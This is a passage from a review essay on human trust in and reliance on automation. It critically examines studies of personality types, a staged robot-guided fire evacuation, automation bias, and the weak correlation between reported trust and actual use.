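| Extraversion (of 5) | 2.99 | 2.74 | 3.54 | 0.05 |

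Performance expectancy is the belief that using an autonomous system will improve one's work. Positive affect means a cheerful, energetic mood, and masculinity here means support for traditional gender roles. Intellect means having wide interests and imagination, and neuroticism is a tendency to feel anxious, angry and sad.

With 28 comparisons and the usual threshold of 0.05, one or two traits should appear to differ by chance alone. Seven appeared to differ, so some of the differences are probably real. However, a strict correction for the number of comparisons would lower the threshold to about 0.002, and none of the seven would meet it. The data therefore suggest that personal traits matter but do not reliably show which ones.

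Bhat and colleagues measured eight of the same traits in a second sample and also found that disbelievers had lower expectations of automation than both other groups. They found disbelievers less extraverted than oscillators, too. They reported a difference in agreeableness as well, but the three groups' average agreeableness was almost identical in Chung and Yang's larger sample.

The finding about expectations is the best supported, and it fits the evidence on the perfect automation schema, in which high expectations are related to how much people trust automation. All-or-none thinking did not differ significantly between the groups in either sample. This is compatible with its link to the loss of trust after errors, because the groups do not measure that loss.

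The evidence on oscillators is weaker because it comes from 14 people. Oscillators had the highest averages on six of the seven traits, which might be partly due to a habit of giving strong answers. Someone who favors the ends of a rating scale will tend to agree strongly that they are cheerful, outgoing and imaginative, and their trust ratings will also move further when something happens.

### Predicting a person's type

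Chung and Yang used the seven traits to build a decision tree, a series of questions that sorts people into groups. For instance, one branch might separate people with low performance expectancy and then divide them by neuroticism. They built the tree on data from 80% of the participants, tested it on the rest and reported 70% accuracy.

This 70% accuracy is no better than that of a guess that ignores the traits. Because 91 of the 130 participants were Bayesian decision makers, assigning every participant to that group would also be right 70% of the time. The tree may still be more useful if it finds many of the disbelievers and oscillators, even if it misclassifies some Bayesian decision makers. Chung and Yang report that it did fairly well at finding the two smaller groups.

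The test was also less independent than it seems, because Chung and Yang had picked the seven traits by comparing the groups in the whole sample. The tree was not trained on the 26 people (a fifth of 130) used to test it, but their data had already influenced which traits it could use. The reported accuracy of 70.0% is also odd. With 26 people, 18 correct predictions would give 69.2% and 19 would give 73.1%. Ninety-one correct predictions out of 130 would give 70.0%, so the figure may describe the full sample.

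In a follow-up with the same data, Chung and Yang compared five other classification methods. Four of them correctly classified 19 of the 26 people in the test group (73.1%), while always guessing the largest group would get about 18 right. Chung and Yang preferred a random forest, which combines many decision trees, because it correctly identified 20 of 25 disbelievers and 12 of 14 oscillators. These 25 disbelievers and 14 oscillators were all the study had, so most of them must have been in the data used to train the random forest. Neither analysis tested the predictions on a new sample.

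Chung and Yang suggest that a system could use such predictions to adapt to its users, for example by encouraging a likely disbeliever to use a reliable detector more. At the current accuracy, waiting for the first trust ratings would be safer. Disbelievers' trust was low throughout, so a few ratings would probably identify them better than a personality questionnaire.

### Traits and dependence

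Hidalgo and colleagues asked whether traits predict how people use a detector. Fifty-two students worked on the tracking and detection tasks, with threats in 30% of the trials. The researchers measured how often participants checked the photographs. They also measured blind compliance, which is reporting a threat after an alert without checking the photographs, and blind reliance, which is reporting nothing without checking them when the detector gives no alarm. "Reliance" here has the narrow sense used in alarm studies.

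Participants who liked taking risks showed less blind reliance (p = 0.012), although accepting a message without checking it seems the riskier choice. Those who tend to put off decisions (p = 0.014) and those who like guidance from others (p = 0.047) also showed less blind reliance. Participants who described themselves as intuitive checked somewhat more often, which surprised the researchers, but this result fell just short of significance (p = 0.056). No trait was related to compliance.

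The finding for people with a rational decision style is unclear. The text describes a strong positive relationship with blind reliance, but the coefficient is negative, at −2.351. It is also implausibly large if it is the change in blind reliance per questionnaire point, since blind reliance only ranges from 0 to 1. The study's summary also lists agreeableness among the traits associated with dependence, but in the results it is related only to the detection score, and only weakly (p = 0.083).

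Chance could explain all of these results. If Hidalgo and colleagues compared 28 traits with five kinds of behaviour, they made 140 comparisons, and about seven should have been significant even if no trait had any effect. They report four, call the study exploratory, and advise caution because of the small sample.

Hidalgo and colleagues report no correlations for any of the seven traits that differed between Chung and Yang's groups. Conversely, risk propensity and decision style did not differ significantly between those groups. The traits associated with trust may therefore differ from those associated with dependence, as Hass's medical screening study also suggested, but a sample of 52 people is too small to rule out moderate effects of expectations or neuroticism on behaviour.

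## An emergency evacuation led by a robot that had already failed

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) staged a fire alarm just after a robot had guided half of the participants badly and half well. All of them followed the robot during the alarm, whereas people in the drone task differed greatly in how they used the same detector.

### The walk, the alarm and the exit

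Wagner, one of the researchers, explains in the slides *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations* that the 26 participants came from Georgia Tech, received $10 and did not know there would be an emergency. A robot first led each of them to a meeting room, taking 13 people there efficiently and 13 by a roundabout route. Schneier (2016), in *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust*, quotes a description of the roundabout guidance, in which the robot, controlled by a hidden researcher, went into the wrong room and drove around in a circle twice before it reached the right one.

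While participants filled in a survey and read an article behind the meeting room's closed door, artificial smoke filled the hallway they had come through and set off an alarm. When they opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, which now glowed with red lights and had white arms for pointing. According to the Georgia Tech Research Institute, where Robinette worked, the robot directed them to an exit at the back of the building. The doorway they had entered through, which had exit signs, was in another direction.

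All 26 participants went where the robot pointed. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, Robinette says the team had expected some people, but not everyone, to trust the robot.

People tend to leave a building by the door they came in through, so the robot probably did change where participants went. But it pointed them away from a smoky hallway and toward another exit, which was not clearly wrong and could have seemed sensible even to someone with a low opinion of the robot. The result shows that participants relied on the robot, but it is weak evidence that they relied on it too much. The "overtrust" in the paper's title is inferred from their behavior.

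Thirteen people is also a small sample for measuring the effect of a failure. If the bad guidance had made 15% of people refuse to follow the robot, there would still be a 12% chance that all 13 followed it. The experiment is evidence against a large effect, though. If only 60% of people would follow a robot that had failed, all 13 would follow it in only about one in 770 such groups.

### Robots that behaved still worse

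The researchers then tested other kinds of failure with 16 more people. In one trial, the robot broke down on the way to the meeting room. A member of the study team apologised, said "The robot is broken again" and gave directions instead. Wagner and two co-authors report in a column for Communications of the ACM that some participants still followed the robot after the alarm. In another trial, with five people, the robot could not move. In the last, with six people, it pointed to a dark room with furniture in the way and no visible exit. Most of the six did not leave the way they had come in.

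R&D World reports that 37 of all 42 people followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. Since the first 26 all followed it, the 16 people in these trials must have included 11 who followed, two who waited and three who left by the marked exit.

Participants questioned the robot's directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency, according to GTRI. Errors it had made a few minutes earlier seem to have had little effect on whether they followed it.

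### Where the earlier failure lost its effect

People unfamiliar with a building may not recognise a detour as a mistake. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) used a roundabout route in a simulated building, and only 64% of pilot participants rated the guidance as bad. But failing to notice the mistake cannot explain how people behaved in the trial where someone announced that the robot was broken.

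Forgetting may matter even over a few minutes. In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015) had a robot make a mistake in a virtual office and then try to regain people's trust, for example by apologizing or promising to do better. These messages worked when given as people were about to choose an exit, but not when given straight after the mistake. In Wagner's slides, the success rate was 23% for early messages and 70% for late ones. With what seems to have been a shorter survey before the alarm, the rates were 33% and 58%. Forgetting would produce this pattern, because after a shorter gap people remember an early apology better, but they also better remember the mistake that a late apology has to make up for. Wagner concludes that memory affects the results without fully explaining them.

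Participants may also have remembered the failure and thought it irrelevant. A reader of Schneier's post objected that trouble finding a meeting room is weak evidence of how well a robot handles emergencies. The Christian Science Monitor reports that the robot had an "Emergency Guide Robot" sign on its side, which was unlit during the walk. So when the robot lit up after the alarm, people could reasonably think that it had started its real job.

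The reasons participants gave afterwards fit this explanation. According to the column in Communications of the ACM, most believed the robot had better information than they did, or that nobody would or could program it to mislead people. The robot's detour on the way to a meeting room was evidence about its performance, but not about its designers' purpose.

GTRI offers a different explanation, that the robot became an "authority figure" that people were more likely to trust under the time pressure of an emergency. Lu, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) studied human guides in *A Virtual Reality Exit Choice Experiment*, where 131 people chose exits during a fire in a virtual metro station. Instructions from fire wardens affected their choices, and the size of the effect could change with how much authority people thought the wardens had.

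If authority and time pressure decided what people did, the robot's bad guidance may have lowered their trust, as a failure usually does, without changing their behavior. Trust and use are only loosely related, so to test this a researcher would need trust ratings from before the walk, just before the alarm and during the alarm.

In virtual evacuations, earlier mistakes did change behaviour. Wagner's *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* describes an experiment in which a robot guided remote participants to a virtual meeting room, either with or without mistakes. After the alarm, a robot either led them to an exit or directed them to the next robot along the route. Some participants also saw a crowd running the other way. The table shows how many followed the robot's guidance.

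| | Robot leads the way | Robots direct people in turn |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| Earlier mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No earlier mistake, crowd going the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Earlier mistake, crowd going the other way | under 12% | 3% |

An earlier mistake by the robot reduced the number of people who followed it by a fifth when there was no crowd, and by about three quarters when a crowd was going the other way. Perhaps doubt about a robot affects what people do only when they can see somewhere else to go. In the physical experiment, the obvious alternative was a hallway full of smoke, and few participants noticed the exit sign.

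### Two explanations of following a faulty system

Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on automated advice even when other evidence contradicts it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) compares two accounts of why it happens.

On the overtrust account, people follow a faulty system because they believe it is better than it is. A participant in the evacuation might assume the robot has a map of the building and knows where the fire is. On the heuristic account, people follow a prompt because that takes less effort than looking for information, and they need no considered belief about the system. The participant opens the door, sees a glowing arm and goes the way it points.

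Many findings fit both accounts. In a 1992 study that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, an automated checklist for pilots in a simulator called for shutting down the engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots who used it, 75% shut down that engine, compared with 25% of those who used a traditional checklist. The pilots may have trusted the automated checklist more than their instruments, or they may not have looked at the instruments.

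Jovchevski and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of automation bias by what people do with contrary evidence. In weak automation bias, someone follows a prompt without consulting the evidence, while in strong automation bias, someone attends to the evidence and follows the prompt anyway. Strong bias is hard to explain as a shortcut, because the person has already done the work a shortcut would save. Weak bias could result from either a shortcut or too much trust, since people who trust a system too much may also stop checking it.

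Researchers can detect strong bias by having people form their own judgement before they see the advice. Rosbach and colleagues (2025) did this with 28 pathology experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue. In 67 of 560 estimates with AI help, the experts adopted a recommendation that contradicted their own assessment, and in 38 of these cases they gave up a correct assessment for a wrong one. Time pressure made the resulting errors larger but no more frequent. This suggests that the experts were not taking a short cut, because one would expect them to do that more often when they were in a hurry.

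However, an expert who is unsure of her own estimate may have good reason to defer to the AI, and the experiment did not control for confidence. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is miscalibrated whenever it exceeds what a system can do, however unsure the person is. The behaviour is overtrust by that definition, but an unsure expert's choice to defer can still be reasonable even if it turns out badly.

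A 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues more clearly supports the overtrust account. Participants saw another player's record, then decided whether to cooperate with that player. Among those who thought the other player very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice, but 44% did so when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged them to. Advice labelled as coming from an expert had no significant effect. Following the expert would have been just as easy, so saving effort cannot fully explain why participants followed the AI.

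Both processes may operate, with differences in effort mattering more when advice is hard to check and differences in belief mattering more when checking takes almost no effort. Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that a belief in the superiority of computers was only weakly related to acting on wrong advice. In their earlier work, where participants could easily see all the relevant information, the same belief strongly predicted who followed advice that contradicted that information.

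The evacuation provides some evidence for each account. Participants focused on the robot and mostly missed the exit sign, as the heuristic account would predict, but they later explained their choices by what they believed the robot knew. An experiment could separate the accounts by having people read the exit sign aloud before they choose where to go. Many of those who would otherwise follow the robot as a short cut should then leave by the marked exit, while those who believe the robot knows better should still follow it. Telling another group that the robot has no map and cannot detect fire should deter people who overtrust it, but have less effect on those who simply go where it points.

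Neither account explains everyone who accepts a risk from a robot. In a study by Booth and colleagues, described in the Communications of the ACM column, a robot at the locked door of a student dormitory asked people to let it in. Of the 15 people who suspected that it might be carrying a bomb, 13 let it in, although they had noticed the danger and did not think the robot was safe.

### Did participants believe in the fire?

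Participants gave the emergency low scores for realism, although their answers showed a noticeable change in confusion. The low scores weaken any conclusion about trust, because people who thought the fire was part of the study risked little by following the robot.

Participants may also have followed the robot because they thought the researchers wanted them to, having been told that the study was partly a test of its ability to guide people to a room. A participant who said that nobody would program the robot to lead people astray may have been trusting the university not to let a robot lead volunteers into a fire. That trust is sensible, but it would be much less reassuring in a burning shopping centre. The trial with the dark room does not remove this objection, because people who feel safe can also walk into a dark room.

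Participants explained their reasons after they had acted, so those reasons may not be accurate. A person who has just followed a robot past an exit sign without thinking may look for a good reason when somebody asks why. In later virtual evacuations, Wagner and his colleagues found that people's recorded movements often conflicted with what they said about their own behaviour.

More realistic experiments are difficult to run because people who panic can hurt themselves, ethics boards have to approve the deception, and word that the fire is fake can spread quickly around a campus. A simpler improvement would be to have a person or an ordinary illuminated sign point to the same exit in the same smoke. If nearly everyone followed the person or the sign too, the robot results would be better evidence of how people behave in staged fires than of how they regard robots.

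### Later evacuation studies

Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, set off a smoke alarm without warning during another physical experiment with a robot. The robot then offered to lead people to a distant, less familiar exit. The study included 112 people, and 95.28% followed. That percentage matches 101 out of 106, so it probably leaves out a few participants. The study supports the finding that most people follow a robot in a staged emergency when they are physically present, but it does not isolate the effect of an earlier failure. That effect is also hard to measure, because if about 95% of people follow a robot anyway, a group of 13 that had seen it perform well would contain, on average, fewer than one person who refused.

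In the simulation by Nayyar and colleagues, explanations from the robot made people more likely to follow it when a crowd was moving in another direction. The explanations might have corrected a false belief about the robot or simply drawn attention to its directions, so this result does not distinguish between the overtrust and heuristic accounts.

*Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) describes a virtual-reality system intended to make simulated emergencies more threatening. It also notes that the role of people's existing attitudes toward automation remains speculative. The 2016 experiment could hardly have revealed that role, because only five people in all the trials did not follow the robot, too few to compare with the rest.

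Designers have still drawn practical conclusions from the work. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) argues for robots that keep out of the way during an evacuation instead of guiding it, partly because people may blindly follow a malfunctioning robot. Robinette and colleagues concluded that robots in dangerous situations must either always work perfectly or clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning. A clear indication may not be enough, since some participants followed the robot after a member of the study team had told them it was broken.

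## A review of 25 correlations between reported trust and use

Robinette and colleagues inferred trust from where people walked during a fire alarm. Many other researchers use how often people rely on an automated system as a measure of trust. This works only if people who trust a system more also use it more. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed experiments that measured both trust and use and found only a weak connection.

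In the abstract of their article, they call the average correlation "quite low" but don't give a number. Patton's 2023 dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, contains an earlier version of the review with a table of the individual correlations, so anyone can check the average.

### The search and the result

Patton searched Google Scholar, the journal *Human Factors* and the proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society for papers that combined "trust" with "dependence", "compliance" or "reliance". She kept those in which participants reported how much they trusted the automation and researchers recorded what participants did. She accepted any trust questionnaire, regardless of when participants filled it in. Dependence meant either switching the automation on or agreeing with its advice. Patton left out papers that reported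 only participants' accuracy, since a person can give the right answer without following the automation's advice.

The 25 correlations come from ten papers, on tasks as different as airport X-ray screening and automatic parking in a Tesla. They range from −0.23 to 0.71, and Patton reports an average of 0.15. A correlation of 0.15 means that differences in trust account for about 2% of the differences in how much people use automation. If trust and use are both roughly normally distributed and we pick two people at random, the one who trusts the system more will also be the one who uses it more about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

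Other parts of the dissertation give the average as 0.13 and 0.11. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) says the published review found no significant correlation between people's trust and their dependence. That summary is probably fair, since Wickens worked on both articles, but it's stronger than the dissertation's table supports.

### Recalculating the average

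The average depends on how much weight each correlation gets.

| Method | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Every correlation counts equally | 0.145 |
| Weighted by number of participants | 0.165 |
| Weighted, without the largest study | 0.10 |
| One average per paper, each paper counting equally | 0.23 |

Patton describes her figure of 0.15 as weighted, but it is closer to the plain average. Weighting by number of participants is also a problem, because several correlations come from the same people. The largest study, by Chien and colleagues, contributes two correlations from 360 people and three from groups of 120. The three groups add up to 360, so the same participants are probably counted three times. These five correlations carry half the total weight. Weighting each paper equally avoids this, but then an experiment with 23 people counts as much as one with 360.

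All four averages are positive and account for between 1% and 5% of the variation in dependence. Nine of the ten papers have a positive average, though one of these is almost zero. A simple test on the ten averages gives a p-value of about 0.01, so the table suggests a weak relationship rather than none. The published analysis may have included other studies or used a stricter test.

The highest correlation, 0.71, comes from an experiment with only six people, so its 95% confidence interval, −0.24 to 0.97, is too wide to show whether the correlation is positive. But chance can't explain all of the variation between studies. In one group of 98 people who screened X-ray images, trust correlated with compliance at −0.22. Among 72 people who used a ship-navigation aid, the correlation was 0.45. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* also describes the relationship as generally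 positive but widely varying in strength, and cites evidence that it is stronger in novel situations.

Some of the variation may come from the kind of dependence that researchers measured. The table groups the correlations by Patton's labels.

| Behaviour | Number of correlations | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 10 | 0.13 | −0.22 to 0.45 |
| Reliance | 9 | 0.21 | 0.11 to 0.47 |
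| Switching the automation on | 6 | 0.07 | −0.23 to 0.71 |

All nine correlations with reliance are positive. In alarm tasks, relying on silence may require more trust than responding to an alert. A screener who has little trust in a scanner may still open every bag it flags, because opening a bag is the cautious choice, but she can leave the other bags closed only by relying on the scanner not to have missed anything. However, nine correlations from a few papers are not much evidence, and one paper reported its significant correlation with reliance but not its non-significant one with compliance.

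### What measurement error does to a correlation

Imprecise measurements make a correlation look smaller than it is. Someone's trust rating depends partly on their mood and on how they read the question, and their behaviour over a few dozen trials depends partly on which trials they happened to get. The standard formula for this effect is:

Observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

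"Reliability" here means how consistent a measure is, with 1 as the maximum, not how often the automation is right. Suppose a trust questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8 and a measure of dependence has a reliability of 0.6. The square root of 0.8 × 0.6 is 0.69, so a true correlation of 0.22 would appear as 0.15. The higher average of 0.23 would correspond to a true correlation of 0.33, and trust would then account for about 11% of the differences in dependence. These reliabilities are only examples, but they show that ordinary measurement error could hide a modest relationship, though probably not a close one.

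Correlations between trust and use also shrink when people differ little in how much they use the aid, for example when almost everyone in an experiment uses it most of the time.

The meaning of "low" also matters. Pharmer and colleagues describe the correlations in their own two experiments as relatively low, but they had predicted only that trust and compliance would share less than half of their variation. One of these experiments appears to be the source of the 0.45 in Patton's table. That correlation accounts for 20% of the variation in compliance, ten times as much as Patton's average correlation does.

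### Trust and looking at the automation

Patton separately analysed monitoring, which means looking at the automation or at the raw data behind its advice. The four correlations between trust and monitoring averaged −0.14. In one of the four studies, people with more trust sought more information, but they did this by clicking to reveal it, which takes more effort than a glance. Without this study, the average was −0.31, so people who trusted the automation more tended to monitor less.

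Patton suggests that monitoring may therefore be the best behavioural measure of trust. But the three remaining correlations come from two groups, one of 35 people and one of six. The correlations are −0.25 and −0.27 in the larger group and −0.41 in the smaller, and the groups are too small for any of these to differ significantly from zero.

Sato, Inman and colleagues (2023) provide better support in *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention*, which combines three of their own experiments. People looked at an automated monitoring system less often when they had more trust in its performance. Trust based on understanding how the system works, or on confidence in its purpose, had no such relationship. A single overall trust score could therefore miss the connection between trust and looking.

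People also look at automation less when they are busy. Patton describes a simulated flight task in which participants looked at the automation less as their workload rose, even though their trust in it fell. A researcher who inferred trust from their eye movements would have concluded that trust had risen.

### Why trust and use can rise together without going together

When automation becomes more reliable, people usually trust it more and depend on it more. Patton found this pattern in every experiment she reviewed that varied reliability and measured both, although *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* cites other studies in which a change in reliability didn't change trust or dependence. The pattern comes from comparing conditions, whereas the 25 correlations compare people. Trust and dependence can rise together across conditions even if the people who trust the automation more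 don't depend on it more, so the pattern isn't enough to justify treating dependence as a measure of trust.

Here are four hypothetical operators who work with the same aid before and after it is improved. "Use" is the share of cases in which they follow its advice.

| Operator | Trust when the aid is right 70% of the time | Use | Trust when the aid is right 90% of the time | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
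| A | 50 | 60% | 70 | 70% |
| B | 60 | 40% | 80 | 50% |
| C | 60 | 80% | 80 | 90% |
| D | 70 | 60% | 90 | 70% |

The improvement raises every operator's trust by 20 points and use by 10, but the correlation between trust and use is exactly zero both before and after it. The operators differ in trust for one set of reasons and in use for another. For example, A may give cautious ratings and D generous ones, while B may be good at the job and like doing it by hand, and C may always be in a hurry. A better aid doesn't change these differences. If a researcher pooled all eight pairs of numbers, the correlation would be 0.27, entirely because of the improvement.

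In the example, trust rises twice as fast as use, as Patton and Wickens also found when they compared conditions. The dissertation reports only that both rose, so the difference in rates is the main addition in the published article. Measurement error alone is unlikely to explain this difference. If the true effects on trust and use were equal, the observed effect on trust would be only about 15% larger than the effect on use, given the reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 used above.

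One reason for the gap may be that people filling in a trust questionnaire rate, more or less directly, how good the system is. They can raise their rating as soon as they notice an improvement, but they may have to give up a routine to change how they work. Someone who already follows the aid nearly all the time also has little room to follow it more.

### Does trust carry the effect of reliability?

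Patton cites three studies in which trust mediated the effect of reliability on dependence. Mediation here means that people trust a more reliable aid more, and this added trust leads them to depend on it more. Researchers estimate this indirect effect by multiplying two numbers: how much reliability raises trust, and how much dependence increases with each additional unit of trust among people whose aids are equally reliable.

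The second number is closely related to the correlations in Patton's table. If those correlations are small, trust can still mediate the effect, but it will account for only part of it. Suppose greater reliability raises trust by 0.8 standard deviations and dependence by 0.4, in line with the two-to-one ratio. If one standard deviation of trust goes with 0.15 standard deviations of dependence, trust accounts for 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12 standard deviations of the increase in dependence, or 30% of the total effect. The other 70% must have another explanation, such as people learning that following the aid earns points without changing their opinion of it.

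These analyses also assume that trust leads to dependence. The engineer Thomas Sheridan argued in 1989 that dependence can lead to trust, because people want to trust the things they depend on. An experiment that varies reliability doesn't show which causes the other, since participants still form their own level of trust.

In a study by Pharmer and colleagues, participants steered a simulated ship away from collisions with help from an aid that recommended which way to turn. The researchers expected people to depend on the aid more when a problem was hard, but participants followed its advice less. The aid made more errors on hard problems, and the researchers found evidence of mediation, in which these errors lowered trust and the lower trust then reduced compliance. Difficulty can therefore increase people's need for an aid while also making its advice worse, which discourages them from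 following it.

### Workload, effort and freedom to choose

In most studies, people depend on automation more as their workload rises. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) also found that army aviators complied more under high workload, but their trust did not predict what they did.

It is less clear how workload affects trust and dependence together. Patton found only three usable studies. In one, people reported more trust and complied more when they were busy, but relied on the automation more when they were not. In another, workload changed neither trust nor reliance. The third is the flight task in which trust fell. None reported enough detail for Patton to calculate how the correlation between trust and dependence changed.

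When people can choose among several levels of automation, they tend to pick one and stay with it. Patton attributes this partly to the mental effort of switching, and cites a small 1995 study in which people with seven hours of training changed levels more often than beginners did. Someone who never changes the level may therefore have no strong opinion of the automation.

Hoff and Bashir proposed that trust and reliance are less closely related when people have little freedom to decide, or can't tell how much the automation is helping them. A screener whose employer requires her to use a scanner will use it whether or not she trusts it. Her trust is still important, because working all day with a machine she doubts is stressful. Patton thinks this effect on people's experience of work is a better reason to study trust than how well trust predicts use.

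### Trust minus self-confidence

Lee and See stressed self-confidence as well as trust. Work by Lee and Moray and by Victor Riley in the 1990s had combined the two in the idea that people switch automation on if they trust it more than their own ability to do the task by hand. Patton tested this idea in three experiments on automation that people can turn on or off, which she calls discretionary automation.

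In the first, about 150 students dispatched trucks as the trucks filled with packages, and matched barcodes at the same time. An automated system could alert them when a truck was full, and it was right on 13 of 15 trials. After working with and without the alerts, students chose twice whether to have them on. Those who never turned them on reported less trust than the others, but trust was about the same among students who used them one time and students who used them both times. Low trust seems to have kept people from using the alerts, while trust beyond a certain level seems to have made little difference. A correlation measures how well a straight line fits the data, so it understates a relationship like this one.

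Self-confidence differed between all three groups and was lowest among students who used the alerts both times. The gap between self-confidence and trust also differed, and was by far the largest among students who never used the alerts.

The third experiment, with 86 people recruited online, shows most clearly how use can change while trust stays the same. Participants moved their own ship around a screen and tried to work out which other ship was following them. An aid could highlight suspicious ships. The task was fairly easy with two other ships and hard with 15 or 28.

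| | 2 ships | 15 ships | 28 ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials with the aid on | 45% | 78% | 83% |
| Average trust | 3.2 | 3.2 to 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Average self-confidence | 3.3 | 2.3 to 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Correlation of trust with use | −0.21 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Correlation of self-confidence with use | −0.30 | −0.18 | −0.09 |

When the number of ships increased from two to 15, use of the automation rose by 33 percentage points, self-confidence fell by almost a full point and trust hardly changed. A researcher who measured trust by use would have wrongly reported a large increase in trust.

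The correlations suggest a pattern that Patton doesn't discuss. People's use of the aid was related to their confidence in themselves when there were two ships, but to their trust in the aid when there were 28. People may mainly consider whether they need help when a task is easy, and whether the particular aid is worth using when the task is so hard that nearly everyone needs help. If so, averaging over many tasks will make trust look unimportant, because it mixes tasks where people need the aid with tasks where they don't. But only about 40 to 45 people did each of the two extreme versions, so the pattern needs a new test.

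Across all versions, use had a correlation of 0.12 with trust, −0.28 with self-confidence and 0.32 with trust minus self-confidence. The difference between the two ratings explains about 10% of the variation in use, only slightly more than the 8% explained by self-confidence alone. Difference scores also have the known weakness of combining the measurement error of both ratings. Patton asked people directly whether they or the automation were better at the task, but their answers predicted use less well (a correlation of 0.24). When she took the number of ships into account, self-confidence still predicted use but trust no longer did.

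People's confidence did not reliably reflect whether they needed help. In Patton's second experiment, which used a similar ship task, the aid raised accuracy from 26% to 43%, but people who did badly on their own were no more likely to turn it on (a correlation of 0.007). In the truck experiment, students performed worse on the harder version, but they did not become significantly less confident or use the alerts more.

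None of this proves that low self-confidence causes people to use automation. Patton asked about trust and self-confidence after participants had made their choices, so some may have lost confidence because they let the aid do the work. Drzakowski's attempt to change screeners' confidence had no detectable effect on their use of the detector. In a 2019 experiment by Wiczorek and Meyer, with an aid that was always on, reliance was related to trust but not to self-confidence. Patton suggests that switching an aid on and following its advice may be different decisions. This is plausible, because people whose aid is always on have to decide how to respond to each recommendation, while leaving an aid off means deciding in advance to do without its advice.

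### Traits that predict trust but not use

In Hass's medical screening study, *Can I get a second opinion?*, people's traits predicted their trust but not their use of the aid. These traits included personality, risk-taking, desire for control and belief in one's own abilities. A weak link between trust and use also helps to explain this result.

If a trait affects use only through trust, its correlation with use equals its correlation with trust multiplied by trust's correlation with use. If those are 0.3 and 0.15, the result is 0.045, and a study would need nearly 4,000 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Even if the true correlation between trust and use were 0.33, the study would need about 800. The studies of personality and automation described so far have had between a few dozen and a few hundred participants.

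Traits can also affect use independently of trust. Someone who likes to master a skill may prefer to work by hand however good the machine is. Hass also tested this kind of explanation, using analyses in which confidence in the automation and a desire for mastery linked people's trust before the task to their use of the aid.

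## Army aviators and collision avoidance: two simulator studies with opposite results

Ranes and colleagues studied people who work with automation for a living and found a pattern like the one in Hass's study. They tested 17 active-duty US Army aviators, who averaged almost 2,200 flight hours, in a simulator. The aviators' general trust in technology predicted how much they trusted the simulator's automation, but neither kind of trust predicted how much they used it.

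Pharmer and colleagues reported the opposite in the same year. Students who trusted a ship-navigation aid more also followed its advice more, with correlations of up to 0.67. The average correlation in Patton's review was only 0.15.

### Four tasks at once

The aviators had to track a target, manage resources, handle communications and monitor systems, all at the same time. Automation could take over any of the four tasks. Aviators could switch it on whenever they liked, or accept a prompt that appeared when their performance dropped too low. Ranes and colleagues call the first delegation and the second compliance. The prompts were offers of help, not warnings. Reliance here means the time the automation was switched on.

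Each aviator completed four trials of about five minutes, two with 70% reliable automation and two with 90% reliable automation. Before the trials, they answered six questions about their propensity to trust automation. After each trial, they filled in the 12-item trust checklist by Jian and colleagues.

Trust in the system was not significantly related to delegation (p = 0.990) or compliance (p = 0.386). General trust was not significantly related to them either, and neither kind of trust predicted reliance (p > 0.48). The automation's reliability also did not significantly affect use, perhaps because the aviators found 70% reliability good enough when they had four tasks to do.

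What the aviators delegated depended heavily on the task. The researchers' counts for each task add up to 68, which matches 17 aviators with four trials each.

| Task | Trials in which aviators delegated it |
|---|---|
| Resource management | 59 of 68 (87%) |
| Tracking | 51 of 68 (75%) |
| Communications | 25 of 68 (37%) |
| System monitoring | 24 of 68 (35%) |

Aviators also rated their workload higher when they accepted a prompt (20.8 on average) than when they did not (15.9). Using the automation improved their scores, but it did not make the work feel easier. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators kept watching the automation after switching it on.

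### What 17 people can show

With 17 people, a simple correlation has to exceed about 0.48 to be statistically significant. The relationship between general trust and trust in the system was barely significant (p = 0.047, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.49). If the true correlation between trust and use were 0.15, a study of this size would detect it less than 10% of the time, and it would miss even a true correlation of 0.45 more than half the time.

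The result for reliance is therefore consistent with a wide range of possibilities. In a simple correlation with 17 people, a p-value of 0.48 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.18, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.33 to 0.61. These figures are approximate because Ranes and colleagues' models included all four trials from each aviator. Repeated trials make the measurements more precise without increasing the number of people in the sample.

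The researchers conclude that task demands, workload and the operator's control over the automation predicted its use better than trust did. But differences between tasks were easier to detect than an effect of general trust. Every aviator did all four tasks, so the researchers could compare tasks within the same person, whereas to find an effect of general trust they had to compare 17 people with one another. The study is therefore only weak evidence that trust doesn't matter, though it is good evidence that the task does.

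### A ship on a collision course

In both experiments by Pharmer and colleagues, students went through 40 encounters with another ship. The aid recommended turning left, turning right or staying on course, and students then had eight seconds to choose. They had learned a navigation rule that favours turning right and passing behind the other ship. After each encounter, they received a score for safety, efficiency and following the rules.

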